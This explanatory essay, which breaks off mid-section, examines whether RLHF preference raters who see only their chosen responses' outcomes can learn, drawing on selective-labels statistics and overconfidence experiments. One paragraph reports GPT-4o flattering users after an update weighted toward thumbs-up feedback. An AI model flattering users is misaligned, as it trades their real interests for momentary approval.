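# Whether preference raters can learn from the consequences of only the responses they chose

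## What do preference raters see after they choose?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of the models' outputs. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, one of the main intuitions behind the method is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. A preference rater is a person who makes such comparisons, either for pay or as the user of a chatbot. In the simplest format, the rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks one. The one they pick is the chosen response, and the other is the rejected response.

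### From choices to a reward

Developers use a large pile of these choices to fit a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. To do that they need an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The prevalent one, according to Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is the Bradley-Terry model:

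$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(R(B) - R(A))}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B, and R(A) and R(B) are the two scores. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for A gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. They then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train the chatbot towards responses with higher scores. Often they repeat the process with new comparisons. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches.

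The formula contains only two scores and a choice, with no term for what happened after somebody used a response. If one response's advice works and the other's fails, that difference affects the reward model only if the rater predicted it.

### Four kinds of information

An example from Anthropic's early labelling instructions illustrates the definitions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes a sample question shown to raters, from someone who has a cat, has just got a dog, and wants the two to get along. One sample answer recommended feeding the animals next to each other at every meal and included an invented statistic. The instructions marked this advice as wrong. Suppose a rival answer recommends separate rooms for the first week. The owner reads both answers, prefers the separate rooms, and follows that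 advice. Two weeks later, the animals are ignoring each other peacefully.

Outcome feedback is information on what happened after someone used a response, such as the peaceful fortnight. The owner has selective feedback because they only learn the outcome of the response they chose. The counterfactual outcome is how the shared meals would have gone. Full feedback would cover both pieces of advice, but it is very hard to get in this case because a cat and a dog meet for the first time only once. Somebody would have to find a second household with very similar animals, or simulate one. Full feedback is easier to get for some other tasks. For example, a programmer with two candidate functions can often run both in a minute.

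The owner will probably conclude, perhaps correctly, that separate rooms were the right choice. But if the cat is easygoing, shared meals would have worked too, and the owner would still have seen the same fortnight with separate rooms. The next section calculates what a long series of such results can and cannot show.

### Paid raters who never find out

Most raters in paid annotation seem to get no feedback on outcomes. Kaufmann and colleagues build this into their definition of a comparison, in which the human passively observes two or more pieces of behaviour and gives a relative judgement, without acting on any of them.

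Published procedures have raters judge responses without seeing what happens when someone uses them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes taking prompts from collections of other people's chats and generating responses with 17 different models. Three to five annotators independently compared each pair and justified their choice in a sentence or two. The people who first wrote the prompts were no longer there to report how a response worked out. For programming questions, annotators also had to check whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style, which they could judge by reading it. Lambert's *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, a guide for raters from June 2023, gives this standard: "Think about which response you would prefer to get back from the chatbot!" Raters can follow that instruction correctly by reporting which response they prefer when they read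 it, without knowing how either would work out.

Some raters can look things up before they choose. The guideline for the human annotators who labelled data for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a suite of reward models, covers web searches and help from language models. A rater with a search engine might well discover that vets advise against shared meals at first, but would still hear nothing after choosing.

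Paid raters do receive another kind of feedback. In the usual quality check, as Bai and colleagues describe it, researchers label a small set of examples themselves, treat those labels as the truth, and compare each rater's work with them and with the work of other raters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the Llama 3 team at Meta also reviewed the collected data to give annotators systematic feedback. Such checks can teach raters a lot about what the researchers want, but they teach raters about consequences only as far as the researchers know them. A rater whose answer matches a mistaken reference label is marked correct.

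Agreement is an unreliable measure even of labelling quality. When Bai and colleagues had their workers review one another's conversations, the workers who brought up harder topics often got lower agreement scores because the choices were harder. The researchers themselves agreed with the workers about 63% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected by chance.

How far this generalises is uncertain, because the companies with the most preference data publish little about how they collect it. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' disclosures, found nothing on the number or demographics of the people who compared responses for Llama 2. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and notes that as of 2026 no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He also reports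 that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models. His example of a typical arrangement is a six-week contract under which an outside vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches. Such a contract seems unlikely to include long-term follow-up, though a company could be doing it without saying so publicly.

### Raters who carry on with their choice

Raters who keep talking to the chatbot after choosing a reply see some of what follows from their choice. The clearest case is the collection of Anthropic's 2022 data. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers open a conversation on a topic of their own, read two possible replies, and "choose one with which to proceed". The worker then wrote the next message and chose again, with the rejected reply dropped each time. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.

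For some choices, those few turns are the consequence that matters. The researchers told workers to value replies that draw out information and so make it easier to help later in the conversation. If a worker picks such a reply, such as a question about the cat's age, they learn within a minute whether the answer improves. They don't learn where the more direct reply would have led. Even what they do see is hard to interpret, because the next two replies could come from the same model or from two different ones, so a disappointing turn might reflect the model that wrote it rather than the earlier choice.

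Whether advice is good or bad depends mostly on what happens outside the chat, and a crowdworker who asks about a cat may not have one. Bai and colleagues told workers to check specific factual claims but did not expect them to do much checking. They report that workers often preferred replies with broken web links, even though one click would have revealed the problem. A consequence can therefore be easy for a rater to check and still not affect the rating.

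In a separate dataset on harmful behaviour, the same researchers reversed the rule. Workers tried to provoke the model, picked the *more* harmful of two replies, and continued from that one, so they saw what followed the reply they thought worse. Raters see the consequences only of the response the procedure carries forward, which need not be the one they think is better.

The record for Llama 2 is less clear because the paper does not specify which response a dialogue continued from. Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two variants of the model, and marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. The dialogues averaged 3.9 turns. Lambert writes that when raters judge every turn, the conversation traditionally continues with the chosen answer, so Meta probably did the same. He adds that a preference is normally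 collected only on the final prompt of a conversation, in which case the rater sees no continuation.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes 8,011 conversations between 1,500 participants and 21 language models. Participants wrote an opening message and rated replies from up to four models on a sliding scale. The software then selected the highest-rated model, and participants had to continue with it for at least one more turn. From the second turn on, they rated two replies from this same model. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns, so participants saw more of the winning model but nothing further from the others. Kirk and colleagues then asked participants how well the winning model had performed and why they had chosen it. Participants had a whole conversation with that model to judge from, but only one reply from each losing model.

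A conversation can continue from a response the rater did not choose. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) used existing conversations. At each turn, annotators read the chat so far and compared the real human reply with a model's reply, without knowing which was which. An annotator who worked through several turns of one conversation in order would have seen what followed the human reply, and so received outcome feedback on it, even after choosing the model's.

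### Users who live with the result

The owner of the cat and the dog is in a better position than any of these raters because the owner has a real problem and two weeks of evidence. Products now collect preferences from such people. Lambert shows a screen on which ChatGPT offered him two completions and asked him to choose, and he mentions image generators that produce several pictures per request and use the user's selection for training. Users of programming assistants make a similar choice when they accept or dismiss suggested code. They soon see whether the code they accepted passes its tests, but not whether the code they dismissed would have passed.

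Only some of this is preference rating in the strict sense, because chatbot users often see a single response with no rejected alternative. They can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but they may do so seconds after the answer appears, before they have acted on it. OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in April 2025, when its GPT-4o model began flattering users after an update. OpenAI later explained that the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. In a statement reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI suspected several changes in combination, so the episode does not show that the thumbs data alone was responsible, but it does illustrate how users can approve of a response on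 first reading that does not serve them later.

Users also give feedback without pressing anything. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) took 300 conversations from a public collection of chatbot logs, removed those that were offensive or not in English, and searched the remaining 223 for replies that commented on the model's last response. They found 101 cases in 77 conversations. In 37 the user repeated or rephrased the request, in 31 the user pointed out an error, with or without a correction, and in 24 the user asked for clarification. Only 9 were positive. The researchers find the imbalance unsurprising, since users have more to gain from correcting a model, which may get them a better answer, than from thanking it.

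Each of these comments concerns the one response that the user received. A rephrased request comes closest to a comparison because it produces a second response. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that the two responses could serve as a preference pair, assuming the second is better, although the user was never asked whether it was.

The logs also differ from the user's own experience, which matters for anyone hoping to study outcomes through them. The contented pet owner, for example, has no reason to come back and report. Anthropic stores the whole related conversation when a user presses one of the thumb buttons, and OpenAI trains ChatGPT on users' conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Either company could therefore learn of an outcome that a user mentions in the chat. If the user doesn't mention it, the user still learns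 from the outcome, or at least becomes more certain, but the developer doesn't find out about it.

### What there is to find out

Suppose a rater makes a few hundred choices like the pet owner's and hears each time how the chosen advice turned out. This might change the rater's discrimination, meaning how often the rater picks the better response when exactly one of the two would turn out well. It might also change the rater's confidence. A rater who claims an 80% chance of being right and is right 65% of the time is overconfident by 15 percentage points. The question is whether feedback on only the chosen responses improves discrimination, or mainly raises confidence and leaves discrimination unchanged.

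The performance of reward models does not show whether human raters can learn from the consequences of their choices. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, meaning that the predicted probability that raters would prefer a response matched how often they did. The helpfulness reward model in *Llama 2* picked the response that raters preferred in 63.2% of held-out helpfulness comparisons, and in 80.7% of those where the rater had marked the choice as significantly better. In both results, the rater's choice counts as the correct answer. If all raters were misled into preferring the advice about shared meals, a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would also score that advice higher.

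A rater's confidence can also affect the training data. Bai and colleagues discarded every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference, so a hesitant rater's mistakes were more likely to be removed than a confident rater's. Meta's researchers added a margin to the formula for fitting the reward model, so that a stronger preference required a wider gap between the two responses' scores. Strength of preference is not quite the same as confidence, although Meta's lowest grade, "negligibly better/unsure", combines them. If selective feedback made a rater surer but no more accurate, the rater would presumably use the top grades more often, and the margin would then push the scores further apart in the wrong direction on every wrong choice.

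## What can the outcomes of chosen responses reveal about the rater's judgement?

Suppose the pet owner asks the chatbot a hundred questions over a year, picks one of two responses each time, follows it, and finds that the advice worked 80 times. Even with this success rate, the owner can't tell whether they are a good judge of advice, because they have no record of how often responses picked at random would have worked.

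### The success rate a rater sees

Call a response good if it would turn out well when someone used it, and bad otherwise. Suppose that each response is good with probability p, the base rate, and that the quality of one response has no bearing on the quality of the other. With probability p², both responses are good and the rater gets a good one whichever they pick. With probability (1−p)², both are bad and nothing the rater does will help. That leaves a probability of 2p(1−p) that exactly one is good. Only in these pairs does the choice matter, and the rater gets it right with probability q, their discrimination. Adding up the two ways of ending with a good response gives the success rate s:

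$$s = p^2 + 2p(1-p)q$$

The same formula is easier to interpret in this form:

$$s = p + p(1-p)(2q-1)$$

The second term is what the rater's judgement adds to the base rate. It is zero for a rater who guesses (q = 0.5), so a guesser's success rate is p. For a perfect rater it is p(1−p), which peaks at 25 percentage points when half of all responses are good. With a good model, most of the success a rater sees comes from the model. For example, if 90% of responses are good, a perfect rater succeeds 99% of the time and a guesser succeeds 90% of the time.

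### Four raters with the same record

The table shows four raters who each see about 80 successes in 100 choices. The last four columns sort the 100 pairs by what would have happened with each response.

| Base rate p | Discrimination q | Both good | Only the chosen one good | Only the rejected one good | Neither good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.00 | 30 | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 49 | 31 | 11 | 9 |
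| 0.80 | 0.50 | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.85 | 0.30 | 72 | 8 | 18 | 2 |

The rater with a base rate of 0.55 makes no avoidable mistakes, because all 20 failures come from pairs in which neither response would have worked. The rater with a base rate of 0.80 does no better than choosing at random. The rater with a base rate of 0.85 picks the worse response in 70% of the pairs in which only one would have worked, but still succeeds 80 times because the model often supplies two good responses.

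None of them can work out which row they are in, because they see only the sum of the two columns in which the chosen response is good and the sum of the two in which it is bad. Rearranging the formula gives q = (s − p²) / 2p(1−p). This is one equation with two unknowns, so s alone does not identify q. A rater with ten thousand outcomes would know s very precisely but still could not work out q. A success rate of 80% rules out base rates below about 55% and above about 89%, but between those limits q can take any value from zero to one.

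Statisticians call the general situation the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives lending and hiring as examples. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer sees how a candidate performs only after hiring them. A preference rater is slightly better off than the bank because every pair produces one outcome, but that outcome always comes from the response the rater favoured.

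### When both responses succeed or fail together

Treating the two outcomes as independent is generous to the rater. An easygoing cat would make both pieces of advice work, and a cat that attacks every dog on sight might defeat both. Two responses from the same model can also share the same mistake. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes within a pair, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means that they always match. The success rate becomes:

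$$s = p + p(1-p)(1-\rho)(2q-1)$$

Positive correlation leaves fewer pairs in which exactly one response is good, so judgement affects fewer outcomes. At ρ = 0.5, there are half as many of these pairs. A perfect rater with a base rate of 0.55 would then succeed only 67% of the time, so the 80% record in the first row of the table would be impossible. With a base rate of 0.70, the rater would need a discrimination of 0.98 instead of 0.74. The guesser's row doesn't change. With a base rate of 0.85, the implied discrimination falls from 0.30 to 0.11. A rater who wrongly assumes independence will therefore think judgement is closer to guessing than it is, whether that judgement is good or bad.

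The rater can't measure ρ from selective feedback either, since that requires seeing both outcomes from the same pairs. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same obstacle in bail decisions. When a judge detains someone before trial, nobody observes what that person would have done if released. Claims about what would have happened to the same person under the other decision depend on the two possible outcomes jointly, and researchers can't establish them from data without an extra assumption, such as monotonicity (roughly, that detention can change people's outcomes in only one direction). The formula for s similarly assumes independence for convenience, and nobody who sees only one outcome per pair can check that assumption.

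### How better models can look like better judgement

The base rate also changes over time. If a rater guesses throughout, q stays at 0.50 and s equals p. When the developer releases better models and p rises from 0.60 to 0.90, the rater's success rate also rises from 60% to 90%. After two years of seeing their failures drop from four in ten to one in ten, the rater could easily conclude that practice has improved their judgement. If they then claim a 90% chance of picking the better response when only one would work, they are overconfident by 40 percentage points.

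The success rate can rise even when the rater's judgement gets worse. If the rater gets lazier over the same period and q falls from 0.70 to 0.40, their success rate still rises from about 70% to 88%. The opposite can happen when a rater moves on to harder questions. If q rises from 0.60 to 0.80 while p drops from 0.70 to 0.50, the success rate falls from 74% to 65%, and the rater may trust their judgement less even though it has improved.

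Drift of this kind seems hard to avoid in RLHF, because the training is meant to produce better responses. Raters could notice that the rejected responses look better than they used to. That would be a useful clue, but it would depend on the same judgement they are trying to assess.

### Why confidence survives poor judgement

The psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth described this problem in *Confidence in Judgment* (1978). They tried to explain why people had great confidence in their judgement when research at the time had shown that experts and non-experts alike substantially lacked ability in many judgement tasks. The tasks they considered have the same form as preference rating. A person judges which action to take, takes it, and later uses the outcome to evaluate the judgement.

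Hiring is the easiest case to picture. An employer interviews applicants, hires the ones who seem promising, and later sees how they do.

| | Would do well | Would do badly |
|---|---|---|
| Hired | The employer sees a success | The employer sees a failure |
| Turned away | Not observed | Not observed |

An employer can see how well the people it hired do, but not how well the people it turned away would have done. It needs to know both to find out whether its interviews work. If 80% of the people hired do well, and 80% of those turned away would have done well too, the interviews don't help the employer pick better people.

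The missing row would be just as informative for a preference rater. Half the responses are chosen and half are rejected, so their success rates average to the overall rate p. If the chosen responses succeed at rate s, the rejected ones succeed at rate 2p − s, whatever the correlation within pairs. For the four raters with the 80% record, the success rate among rejected responses would be 30%, 60%, 80% and 90%.

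*Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), Einhorn and Hogarth's later survey for the *Annual Review of Psychology*, lists three features of a task that together can produce encouraging outcomes despite poor judgement. One is the base rate, worked through above.

The selection ratio, the share of candidates who get picked, also affects the success rate. Suppose half of all applicants would do well, and that interview scores and later performance follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5. An employer who hires the top-scoring half will see about 67% of them succeed. If the same employer hires only the top tenth, about 84% succeed, even though the employer's judgement has not improved. The selection ratio is always one half in a pairwise comparison, but some rating tasks offer more choice, such as the up to four opening replies in the study by Kirk and colleagues. With a base rate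 of 0.55 and independent outcomes, a perfect rater goes from 80% success with two responses to 96% with four. Someone who guesses stays at 55% in both cases, so a lower selection ratio makes raters look more skilled only if they already have some skill.

The remaining feature is the effect of the decision itself on the outcome. Einhorn and Hogarth's example is a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can predict which customers will tip well and gives them better service. If good service brings bigger tips, his predictions come true even if he has no ability to predict anything. Similarly, once the pet owner has decided that separate rooms are the right answer, they will probably keep the doors shut for the full week and try again after a bad day, whereas they might have given up on shared meals after the first growl. Suppose a rater chooses by guessing. If 60% of responses work when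 followed without much care, and extra effort rescues half of the rest, the rater will see an 80% success rate.

In 1978, Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model that combined these features with the accuracy of the judgement and the frequency and importance of positive and negative outcomes. They found a wide range of conditions in which people could learn and maintain overconfidence in poor judgement. The model showed that this can happen, but it takes experiments to find out whether real people do become overconfident in this way.

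An alert rater could avoid this mistake by remembering that a row is missing, but Einhorn and Hogarth were pessimistic about this. They point to experiments with simulated opinion polls in which William Estes found that people remembered outcomes as frequencies, not probabilities. Turning a frequency into a probability requires keeping track of the times when the event did not happen, which takes more attention and memory. A rater who remembers "lots of good results" has already forgotten the 20 failures they did see, and they never saw the outcomes of the 100 rejected responses.

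It can also be unclear what a good outcome reinforces. Einhorn and Hogarth imagine a consumer who buys a product only if it passes every one of several tests, and who is happy with most purchases. The satisfaction might strengthen the consumer's attachment to those products, to the rule, or to both. Raters also use rules, such as preferring answers that cite sources and avoid jargon. If 90% of responses are good, almost any rule will pick a good one nine times out of ten, including a rule of picking the longer answer. Einhorn called such situations outcome-irrelevant learning structures. In them, good outcomes can be useless or even harmful for correcting poor judgement if the person misunderstands how the task works.

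### Good choices with bad results

Real advice usually has some chance of working, though so far we have treated each response as simply good or bad. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which proposes a way to assess the decisions of language models, argues that outcomes measure the wrong thing because they also depend on chance, which the decision maker can't control. It says outcomes directly measure decision quality only under strong assumptions, for instance that the decision maker has good incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities.

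A rater's measured q can be well below 100% even when no one could choose better without knowing the outcomes in advance. Suppose one response in every pair has an 80% chance of working and the other has a 60% chance, independently, and the rater always picks the one with the better chance. Only the chosen response works in 32% of pairs (0.8 × 0.4), and only the rejected one would have worked in 12% (0.2 × 0.6). The rater's discrimination, q, measured by outcomes, is therefore 32/44, or about 73%, and even full feedback would not change that limit.

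Raters who know all this may still take a failure as proof of a mistake. Einhorn and Hogarth thought people can't ignore outcomes when they evaluate decisions, partly because outcomes are visible and often clear, while the quality of a decision process is hard to assess.

### Why undervalued responses stay undervalued

Raters who see only the outcomes of the responses they chose are more likely to correct overestimates than underestimates. A rater who thinks too highly of some kind of response will keep choosing it, see it fail, and think again. If they think too little of it, they will reject it and never see the outcomes that could correct their mistake. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. They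 argued that ordinary learning from experience could explain why people and organisations so often seem averse to risk and resistant to change, which others had attributed to character or culture.

A small calculation shows how the bias arises. Suppose replies that begin with a clarifying question work 70% of the time, and a large group of raters each try three. Raters keep choosing these replies if at least two succeed, and otherwise stop for good. About 22% will stop, still believing that clarifying questions work a third of the time or never. Many of those who continue saw three successes and at first thought that clarifying questions always work, but further experience brings their estimates down to 70%. The final estimate averages about 61% across the whole group, so the group underrates clarifying questions even though no rater reasoned badly about what they saw.

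Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) proves that the negative bias remains even if learners merely choose an option less often when they think it inferior, instead of giving it up completely. Suppose the disappointed raters in the example try three more clarifying questions while the others try thirty more. The average estimate rises to about 66%, which is closer to 70% but still too low. Denrell also shows that most learners who update their beliefs by the rules of probability end up underestimating an option, so careful reasoning about one's own results does not fully protect against this error.

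Pairwise rating partly remedies this, because the rater sometimes has to choose between two responses of a kind they dislike. If 30% of responses begin with a clarifying question, both responses do in about 9% of pairs, but if only 10% do, that falls to 1%. Training on these raters' choices could make such pairs even rarer, since the model would presumably produce fewer clarifying questions in the next round.

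Information can also become outdated. *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007) models a decision maker who accepts or rejects a series of opportunities. Each acceptance makes the information available for later decisions more precise, and each rejection returns the accumulated information to a baseline. If something similar holds for raters, someone who has rejected one model's answers for months may be judging it on an impression that was accurate for an earlier version.

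### What a rater can still learn

Selective feedback is useful because it directly measures how often chosen responses work. If 80 out of 100 chosen responses worked, the owner has a fair estimate of how far to trust the next one, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. This estimate doesn't require knowing p or q, and it holds as long as the questions and models stay much the same. For many purposes, it is more useful than the success rate of rejected responses. An owner deciding whether to follow the chosen advice or ring a vet mainly needs to know how often chosen advice works. Feedback can also correct one kind of overconfidence, since a rater who expected 95% of their chosen responses to work will find out that they were wrong. But they can still believe that the response they picked was better than the one they rejected.

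Outcomes also show more than whether a response succeeded. A programmer whose chosen function crashes on an empty list sees an error message, learns to look for that fault, and may spot it in either candidate before choosing next time. An owner who kept the animals apart and then saw the dog guarding its bowl has some evidence about how shared meals would have gone. Learning from such details seems to be the most natural way people might learn from one-sided feedback, and the formula for s leaves it out. This kind of learning relies on the rater extrapolating correctly from responses they used to responses they didn't. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that a statistical model's extrapolations to unobserved cases may be wrong, and the same caution applies to people.

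If the rater knows the base rate p, and outcomes within pairs are independent, the formula gives the rater's discrimination, q. With p = 0.70 and s = 0.80, q is 0.74, well above the 0.50 expected from guessing. The base rate could come from trying out responses that nobody had selected, for example through random audits, but it needs to be accurate. With s = 0.80, a base rate of 0.75 implies a q of 0.63, which is better than guessing, while a base rate of 0.85 implies 0.30, which is much worse. The rater also needs many outcomes. With a known base rate of 0.80 and 240 successes in 300 choices, the estimate of q is 0.50, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.64. Even a rough base rate can still show whether the rater is doing better than chance. If s is clearly above p, the rater is doing better than chance, and this holds for any correlation within pairs short of a perfect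 one.

A rater who sometimes picks long answers and sometimes short ones can compare how the two kinds turn out. They will never learn how the rejected answer to a particular question would have turned out, but they may learn which kind to favour next time. The comparison can mislead them if they choose the two kinds in different circumstances. Suppose long answers work 95% of the time on easy questions and 60% on hard ones, while short answers work 90% and 40% of the time. Long answers are better for both. But a rater who picks short answers for easy questions and long answers for hard ones will see short answers succeed 90% of the time and long answers 60%, and will probably conclude that short answers are better.

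*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives conditions under which such comparisons are sound, in a setting where researchers want to know whether an algorithm could improve on human decisions. For some measures of error, the available data give only a range of possible answers unless further assumptions are made. Two assumptions together allow an exact answer. In preference rating, the first, that data are "missing at random", would mean that among responses with the same recorded features, the rater's choice is unrelated to how the response would have turned out. The second, overlap, would mean that responses with every combination of features have a real chance of being chosen. The rater in the example with long and short answers violates overlap because they never pick a short answer to a hard question.

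Skilled raters will tend to violate the first assumption. If a rater notices something in a response that predicts success but that nobody recorded, their choices depend on the outcome in a way an outside analyst can't correct for. The rater is better placed to do so, because they may know what they noticed.

When two raters read the same pair, choose different responses, and each follow their own choice in similar circumstances, they observe both outcomes between them. Research on selective labels relies on the same kind of variation. According to *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a method from Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) uses differences between human decision makers to avoid filling in all the missing outcomes. This doesn't help when everyone makes the same choice. If every owner rejects the shared meals,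 nobody tries them, and pooling the owners' experience adds nothing about that advice. For medical cases like this, where the relevant outcome went unobserved, the 2026 paper uses experts' guesses about what would have happened, which it describes as imperfect.

**Choices that vary at random.** A branch of statistics and computer science studies learning from selective feedback. Its standard problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, in which a gambler faces several machines with unknown odds and sees only the payout of the machine they play. Good strategies find the best machine in the long run by sometimes playing machines that look worse. Learning from one-sided feedback is therefore possible, but the learner needs a reason to keep trying the alternatives.

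Raters could easily get some of this variation by flipping a coin whenever they have no real preference. Suppose a rater does this for 200 pairs, each with one long and one short answer, and the coin picks each kind 100 times. If the long answers work 70 times and the short ones 55 times, the difference is a little over two standard errors, which is reasonable evidence that the rater should favour long answers when in doubt. It is not evidence about pairs where the rater had a firm opinion, and a confident mistake on those pairs would do the most damage to a reward model.

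To learn whether a firm opinion is right, the rater would sometimes have to act against it. Einhorn and Hogarth's waiter could test his predictions by giving poor service to some of the customers he expects to tip well, and good service to some he expects to tip badly. If his predictions are accurate, the test will cost him money. The pet owner would have to follow advice they expect to end in a fight. Einhorn and Hogarth thought this dilemma was quite common, and doubted that people aware of it would choose to learn.

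## Do people who see only the outcomes of their choices become overconfident?

Einhorn and Hogarth's model explains how selective feedback could make people overconfident, but only experiments can show whether it does. The most direct experiment would split a few hundred preference raters into three groups. After each choice between two responses, one group would see no outcomes, one would see the outcome of the chosen response, and one would see the outcomes of both. All raters would also estimate the probability that they had chosen the better response. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment as of October 2026, so the evidence has to come from studies in which people chose between abstract symbols, picked lotteries or forecast inflation.

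People who saw only the outcomes of their own choices were clearly overconfident in some conditions of these experiments and hardly overconfident in others. They were most overconfident in the condition most like rating a good chatbot's answers. They learned to choose fairly well in some experiments and learned almost nothing in others.

### The closest studies of AI text

*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how users informally test language models, asked six annotators to judge 12 items each and report their confidence. For each item, they read a description of a user, a coding prompt and two responses, chose the response that suited that user better, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They were instructed not to judge correctness. There was no correct answer to compare their choices against, so we can't tell whether annotators who reported high confidence were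 overconfident.

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) varied feedback and measured confidence while studying a different question, whether people can tell AI-generated texts from human ones. They showed 254 native Czech speakers 17 pairs of short texts, each with one text by a person and one by GPT-4o. Participants said which was which and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers randomly assigned them to learn whether they were right either after every pair or only at the end.

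People with feedback were right 65.1% of the time, and people without it 55.4%. Average confidence was nearly the same, at 4.2 and 4.3, but the feedback group's confidence matched its accuracy more closely. People without feedback made the most mistakes when they were most confident, and the answers they gave the highest confidence rating were right less than half the time. Several of them were repeatedly wrong, probably because they had settled on a bad rule and never learned it was wrong. Many participants began with mistaken ideas about AI writing, such as how stiff it would be.

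This result is encouraging, but the participants in effect got full feedback. Exactly one text in each pair was written by a person, so participants who learned that their pick was wrong also learned that the other text was right. A pet owner who tries separate rooms without success does not learn whether shared meals would have worked. The group without feedback is the better match for most paid raters, who never learn how their choices turned out.

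### Symbols that win and lose money

*Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning* (Lebreton, Bacily and colleagues, 2019) provides the best measurement of overconfidence under selective feedback. In its second experiment, 18 participants repeatedly chose between two abstract symbols. One symbol in each pair had a 75% chance of giving the better of two payoffs, and the other had a 25% chance. The payoffs were gains of €1 or 10 cents in some pairs and losses of 10 cents or €1 in others.

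For some pairs, participants then saw only the payoff of the symbol they had picked, which is selective feedback. For others, they saw both payoffs. Each of the four kinds of pair came up 24 times in each of three sessions, so each participant made 72 choices for each kind.

Before seeing any payoff, participants stated the probability, from 50% to 100%, that they had picked the better symbol. The researchers set the payment so that participants did best by answering honestly. A computer drew a random number between 50% and 100%. If the number was higher than the participant's stated confidence, the participant got a lottery ticket with that chance of winning €5. Otherwise, the participant won €5 if they had picked the better symbol. Someone who was 70% sure but claimed 90% would sometimes keep a 70% bet when they could have had an 80% ticket. If they claimed 50%, they would sometimes swap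 the 70% bet for a 60% ticket.

The table gives the average overconfidence in percentage points.

| | Only the chosen outcome shown | Both outcomes shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gain pairs | 14.0 | 2.5 |
| Loss pairs | 1.6 | about −1.8 |

(The last figure follows from the other three and the overall average of 4.1.)

In the experiment, people were more overconfident when they saw one outcome than when they saw both (P = 0.01), and more overconfident about gains than about losses (P = 0.02). Showing both outcomes reduced overconfidence by about 11 points in gain pairs and 3 points in loss pairs, but a gap at least this large would appear about one time in six if the true reductions were equal (P = 0.17). The data therefore don't establish that selective feedback causes overconfidence only in gain pairs. The 14-point estimate, which has a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 22, is also imprecise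 because there were so few participants.

The main result has been replicated once. *Neural and computational underpinnings of biased confidence in human reinforcement learning* (Ting, Salem-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) repeated the task with 40 people in a brain scanner. Seeing both outcomes again reduced overconfidence (P < 0.001), and participants were again overconfident in gain pairs when they saw only the outcome of their choice. Averaged over all four conditions, they were neither overconfident nor underconfident. The evidence that the benefit of full feedback differs between gain and loss pairs was even weaker than before (P = 0.45). Three of the 2019 researchers also worked on this study, so an independent replication would still be useful.

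Overconfidence can fall because people become less confident or because they choose better. In both studies, people chose better when they saw both outcomes. *Implicit Counterfactual Effect in Partial Feedback Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar task in which people who saw only the chosen outcome picked the better option 76% of the time, while a separate group who saw both outcomes did so 88% of the time.

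Confidence did not follow accuracy closely. In the first experiment by Lebreton and colleagues, a different group of 18 participants rated how sure they were from 0 to 10, with no payment for accurate ratings. Overall, they were about as confident when they saw only the outcome of their choice (selective feedback) as when they saw both outcomes (full feedback). Their average rating for gain pairs was 6.9 with selective feedback and 6.6 with full feedback. For loss pairs, it was 4.7 and 5.2, respectively.

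The 76% is encouraging for preference raters. The symbols meant nothing at first, so everyone started at 50%, and people who saw only the outcomes of their own choices still learned a lot. But the same symbols appeared repeatedly, so a participant who was unsure about one could pick it next time and see its outcome. A rater can try another response of the same kind, but will rarely be able to go back and try the rejected response itself.

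### Why winning makes people surer

Lebreton and colleagues explain the difference between gains and losses with the context value, the learner's running estimate of how much a pair pays on average. People felt surer of their choice when the pair paid more on average, although such pairs were no easier to judge. In the second experiment, the context value predicted confidence (P = 0.01) but not accuracy (P = 0.29).

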